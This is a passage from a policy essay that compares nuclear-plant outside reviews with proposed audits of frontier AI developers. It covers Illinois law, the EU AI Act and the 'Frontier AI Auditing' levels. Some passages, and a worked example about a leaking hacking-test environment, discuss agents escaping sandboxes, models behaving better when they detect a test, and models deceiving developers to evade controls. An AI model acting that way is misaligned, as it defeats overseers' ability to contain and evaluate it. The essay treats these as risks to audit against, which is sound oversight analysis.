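| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission, for models on the EU market |
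| White House Accord | The company | The company's board committee | Nobody outside the company |

The federal government also has a process for examining the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release. President Trump ordered it in June, and participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates complained that the framework was confidential and asked Trump to publish it.

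Congress could strengthen the state audit laws or override them. A draft federal bill in June would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

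Technology companies have a fair point that 50 different rulebooks would be expensive, especially for small firms. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but it's unclear whether Trump would sign an audit law they passed.

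### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed design for these audits. It proposes that outsiders use confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally and how managers make safety decisions.

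The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system.
- **Level 2** involves more confidential access, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
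- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less on trust. At level 4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The researchers who proposed these audit levels admit that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Level 4 would be a very high standard even in nuclear power, where the operator of Davis-Besse misled the NRC. A developer that advertises an audit should therefore have to state the audit's level, because readers might otherwise assume that the auditor would have caught a lie.

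To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for them to disclose financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving in either direction between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

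Auditors' shares need particular attention, because many people qualified to audit an AI developer have worked for one and may have been paid partly in shares. If an auditor still owned $2 million of the developer's stock and a bad report lowered its price by 5%, the auditor would lose $100,000, even if the audit fee were fixed. Disclosing the shares would warn readers but wouldn't remove the incentive to write a favorable report. Illinois bans a financial interest between the developer and the "third party", which clearly covers an audit firm. It's less clear that the ban covers the firm's employees, whose conflicts the report has to list. The simplest rule would bar everyone on the audit team from owning shares in the developer or a close competitor.

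Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors, helped write the proposal. They know better than most people what access an auditor needs, but their organisations could also gain work and influence from a larger auditing industry. The proposal partly deals with this conflict of interest by recommending an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

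### Comparing the functions

| Function | Nuclear practice | Nearest AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The NRC interviewed and approved Millstone's reviewers | Illinois requires competence and bans financial interests | A regulator's veto |
| Payment | Millstone's operator paid, and its Unit 3 reviewer couldn't seek new work from the owner for a year | Fees can't depend on results in Illinois or under SB 813 | A limit on later work |
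| Access | The NRC received findings at the same time as the company | Illinois auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary | Simultaneous drafts and protected interviews |
| Technical check | Engineers compared the plant with its licensed design | Illinois auditors compare conduct with the developer's framework; the EU can test models | An agreed standard |
| Closure | The NRC decided whether a checklist item was finished | The Accord gives the job to a board committee | A decision by someone outside the company |
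| Follow-up | Davis-Besse had outside assessments every year for five years | Illinois requires yearly audits with no end date | A duty to retest earlier faults |
| Stop power | The NRC could keep a reactor shut | The EU can have a model withdrawn from its market | Power over internal training and testing |

The appointment of reviewers would be the easiest part of the nuclear model to copy. Illinois could let the attorney general block a developer's choice of auditor, as the OCC can with a bank's consultant. The state could also require developers to use organisations that California has designated, and could assign those organisations at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors.

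Illinois already charges large developers their share of the cost of administering the act. It could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself, so the developer would no longer decide who gets the next contract. The current rule only bars fees that depend on the audit's result, so a developer can still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

Legislators should specify what happens to drafts of the auditor's report, since a developer can ask for softer wording and the state will see only the final version, with redactions. They should also protect employees who talk to the auditor. Illinois protects safety staff who report dangers to state officials, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to the auditor, so an engineer might reasonably decide that talking to the auditor is too risky.

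The biggest gap is in confirming repairs. An Illinois auditor can describe a deviation and recommend a correction, but nobody has to certify that the developer made it. Next year's auditor may notice if the developer allows enough time to look. The Accord assigns the job to a board committee, which has the same weakness as the directors who received the annual reports at BP. A regulator could close this gap cheaply by keeping a public list of open findings and removing each one only after an outsider has retested the repair.

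AI law could handle follow-up better than nuclear practice has. The Illinois audits continue for as long as a developer meets the threshold, while the assessments at Davis-Besse ended on schedule. Illinois law also calls for a summary of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months. Legislators would only have to add a rule that each audit start with the faults found in the previous one.

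### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

Sargent & Lundy could count 1,100 possible discrepancies at Millstone because it could compare pipes and calculations with the reactor's licensed design. AI models have no comparable specification, because developers train them rather than design them part by part. Reviewers can test for particular behaviour, but they can't check a model against a design to find and count all its unwanted tendencies.

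A shut reactor also changes little while reviewers examine it. The review of Millstone's Unit 3 took about a year, and an AI developer might replace its best model twice in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to expire automatically when those conditions change.

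There are also too few reviewers. The review of Unit 3 took about 160,000 hours, while Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take about 3,800 if the whole team works full time. The EU's voluntary code of practice excuses a developer from outside evaluation of a model if the developer searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. Six companies looking for auditors by the same deadline will make the shortage worse. An auditor with plenty of offers can refuse a client that resists giving it access, but it may also take on more work than it can do well.

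Secrecy is a more serious concern for AI than for nuclear plants. Sargent & Lundy put each discrepancy on a public website within two working days. If an AI auditor were that quick to publish a flaw in a monitoring system, attackers might exploit it before the developer could fix it. Competitors could also learn a lot from published details of training methods, whereas an electricity company gains little from reading another plant's valve calculations.

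Finally, a model may behave better when it can tell it's being tested, unlike a valve, which works the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Little Harbor's reviewers faced a similar problem with frightened workers at Millstone, and partly got around it by examining case files.

The same answer works for much of AI. An auditor may not be able to prove that a model is safe, but can establish whether the company did what it promised. Server logs show which systems a model contacted during ordinary use, when nothing in particular indicated that it was being tested. Other records show how long an alert went unanswered, who approved a release and whether anybody objected. Reviewers can audit these processes now, without an agreed specification for the model, and they usually outlast any single model.

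AI developers can also protect secrets in ways that other industries already use. Illinois lets developers keep sensitive documents on their own premises, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. An auditor can delay publishing a flaw until the developer has repaired it. These measures don't solve the problem of judging a model's hidden tendencies, and a clean audit of a company's processes doesn't show that its models have none.

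### A worked example: a leaking test environment

Suppose an AI regulator had powers like the NRC's, and its inspectors discovered that a developer's hacking tests weren't cut off from the internet as they should have been. A server meant only to supply approved software to the test environment had also been passing on other traffic. Logs showed 12 separate leaks over the past year.

The regulator issues a finding, with the logs as evidence, and orders the developer to stop running agents with hacking tools in any environment that uses that type of server. Other research can continue, so the order disrupts the developer's work much less than a general shutdown would. The developer must also preserve the logs, the server settings and the exact version of the model, because a routine update could otherwise erase most of the evidence within weeks. It must give the regulator digital fingerprints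 of the files so that anyone can detect later changes.

The developer then proposes an outside reviewer. The regulator asks for each team member's qualifications, shareholdings and past work for the developer, and interviews them before approving the choice. The developer deposits the full budget with the regulator. The terms of reference cover the leak, its causes, similar faults elsewhere and how staff responded to warnings.

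Before the reviewer starts testing, the developer has to complete its own search and submit a list of all its test environments. Suppose it lists 400 and reports that 30 use the faulty type of server. If these were pipes in a reactor, the reviewer would have to sample the other 370, and a random sample of 60 could find no leaks even if about 16 of the 370 leaked. Software is easier to check because the reviewer can run the same test in all 400 environments. If the test finds a 31st leak, the developer's search was incomplete, and the regulator should widen the review.

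An automatic test covers only the escape routes its author thought of, so the reviewer also picks a few environments and follows each one from the written policy through the network design and actual settings to the traffic logs. They trigger a harmless alarm on a Saturday night to see whether anybody responds. They privately interview engineers chosen from the full staff list, and ask whether anyone had reported the leak before and what happened next.

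If the developer runs an agent in the new environment and it doesn't escape, that is only weak evidence that the repair works. After 300 runs without an escape, the true rate could still be about 1%, and a developer that carries out 10,000 runs a week could then have 100 escapes a week. The agent might also have recognised the test and not tried to escape. It's better for the reviewer to attack the barrier directly, using every password and permission an agent would have, and the help of skilled human hackers, to try to reach a computer outside the environment.

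The reviewer sends the draft to the developer and the regulator at the same time, and records every comment. The regulator then applies the three tests for closing a finding:

| Test | Evidence the regulator needs |
|---|---|
| Completed | Records showing that the developer replaced the server type in all affected environments |
| Verified | The reviewer's own attacks on the repaired environments, with the raw results |
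| Effective | Three months of normal use without a leak, checked against independent network logs |

Three months is long enough here because the leaks had been appearing about once a month. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of no leaks for three months would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Nobody can learn whether the repair works in normal use while the tests are suspended, so the regulator could lift its order once the reviewer has verified the repair, and keep the finding open until the three months are over.

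An unrecorded leak would make this calculation wrong, so the logs should come from equipment that neither the agents nor the test team can alter. After closure, the isolation test should run automatically whenever somebody changes an environment. The reviewer should return after six months, and again before the developer tests a much more capable model, because that model may find a route that earlier ones missed.

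No American authority could carry out this whole procedure today. Illinois might not hear about the leak, because its law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury, or a disaster on the scale the act defines as catastrophic. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. They would not have to report a harmless leak through a badly configured server. The yearly auditor could catch the leak if the developer had promised isolation in its framework, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty for breaking that promise. A state would probably have to persuade a judge to halt the tests, as California is trying to do.

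### The model depends on a strong regulator

Much of what worked at Millstone depended on the NRC's own staff, who vetted the outside reviewers and checked their work. An outside reviewer can add to a capable regulator's work, but can't make up for a lack of staff who can understand the report. Illinois has given part of the job to an emergency management agency, which will need to hire people who understand AI. The state can pay for them with the fees it charges large developers, which are supposed to cover its costs.

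The NRC is now getting weaker. GAO, which criticised the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse, has reported that the agency is losing staff. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to cut the functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that has advised on reactor safety since the 1950s, to the legal minimum. The order also directed that the committee's reviews focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. A rule narrowed the committee's role in November 2026.

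The NRC essentially argues that expert time is scarce and should go where the risk is. Its own staff still review each application, and a second review of a familiar design by a committee may delay a reactor without making it safer. Congress also pushed for speed in a bipartisan 2024 law that told the agency to license reactors more efficiently. The NRC's argument is reasonable when applied to paperwork for a design it has approved several times. It is less convincing when the agency is also losing staff, because they would have to catch any problems in what the committee no longer reviews. Familiar designs can still develop problems, as Davis-Besse showed when a hole appeared in a reactor of a familiar type that had been running for more than 20 years.
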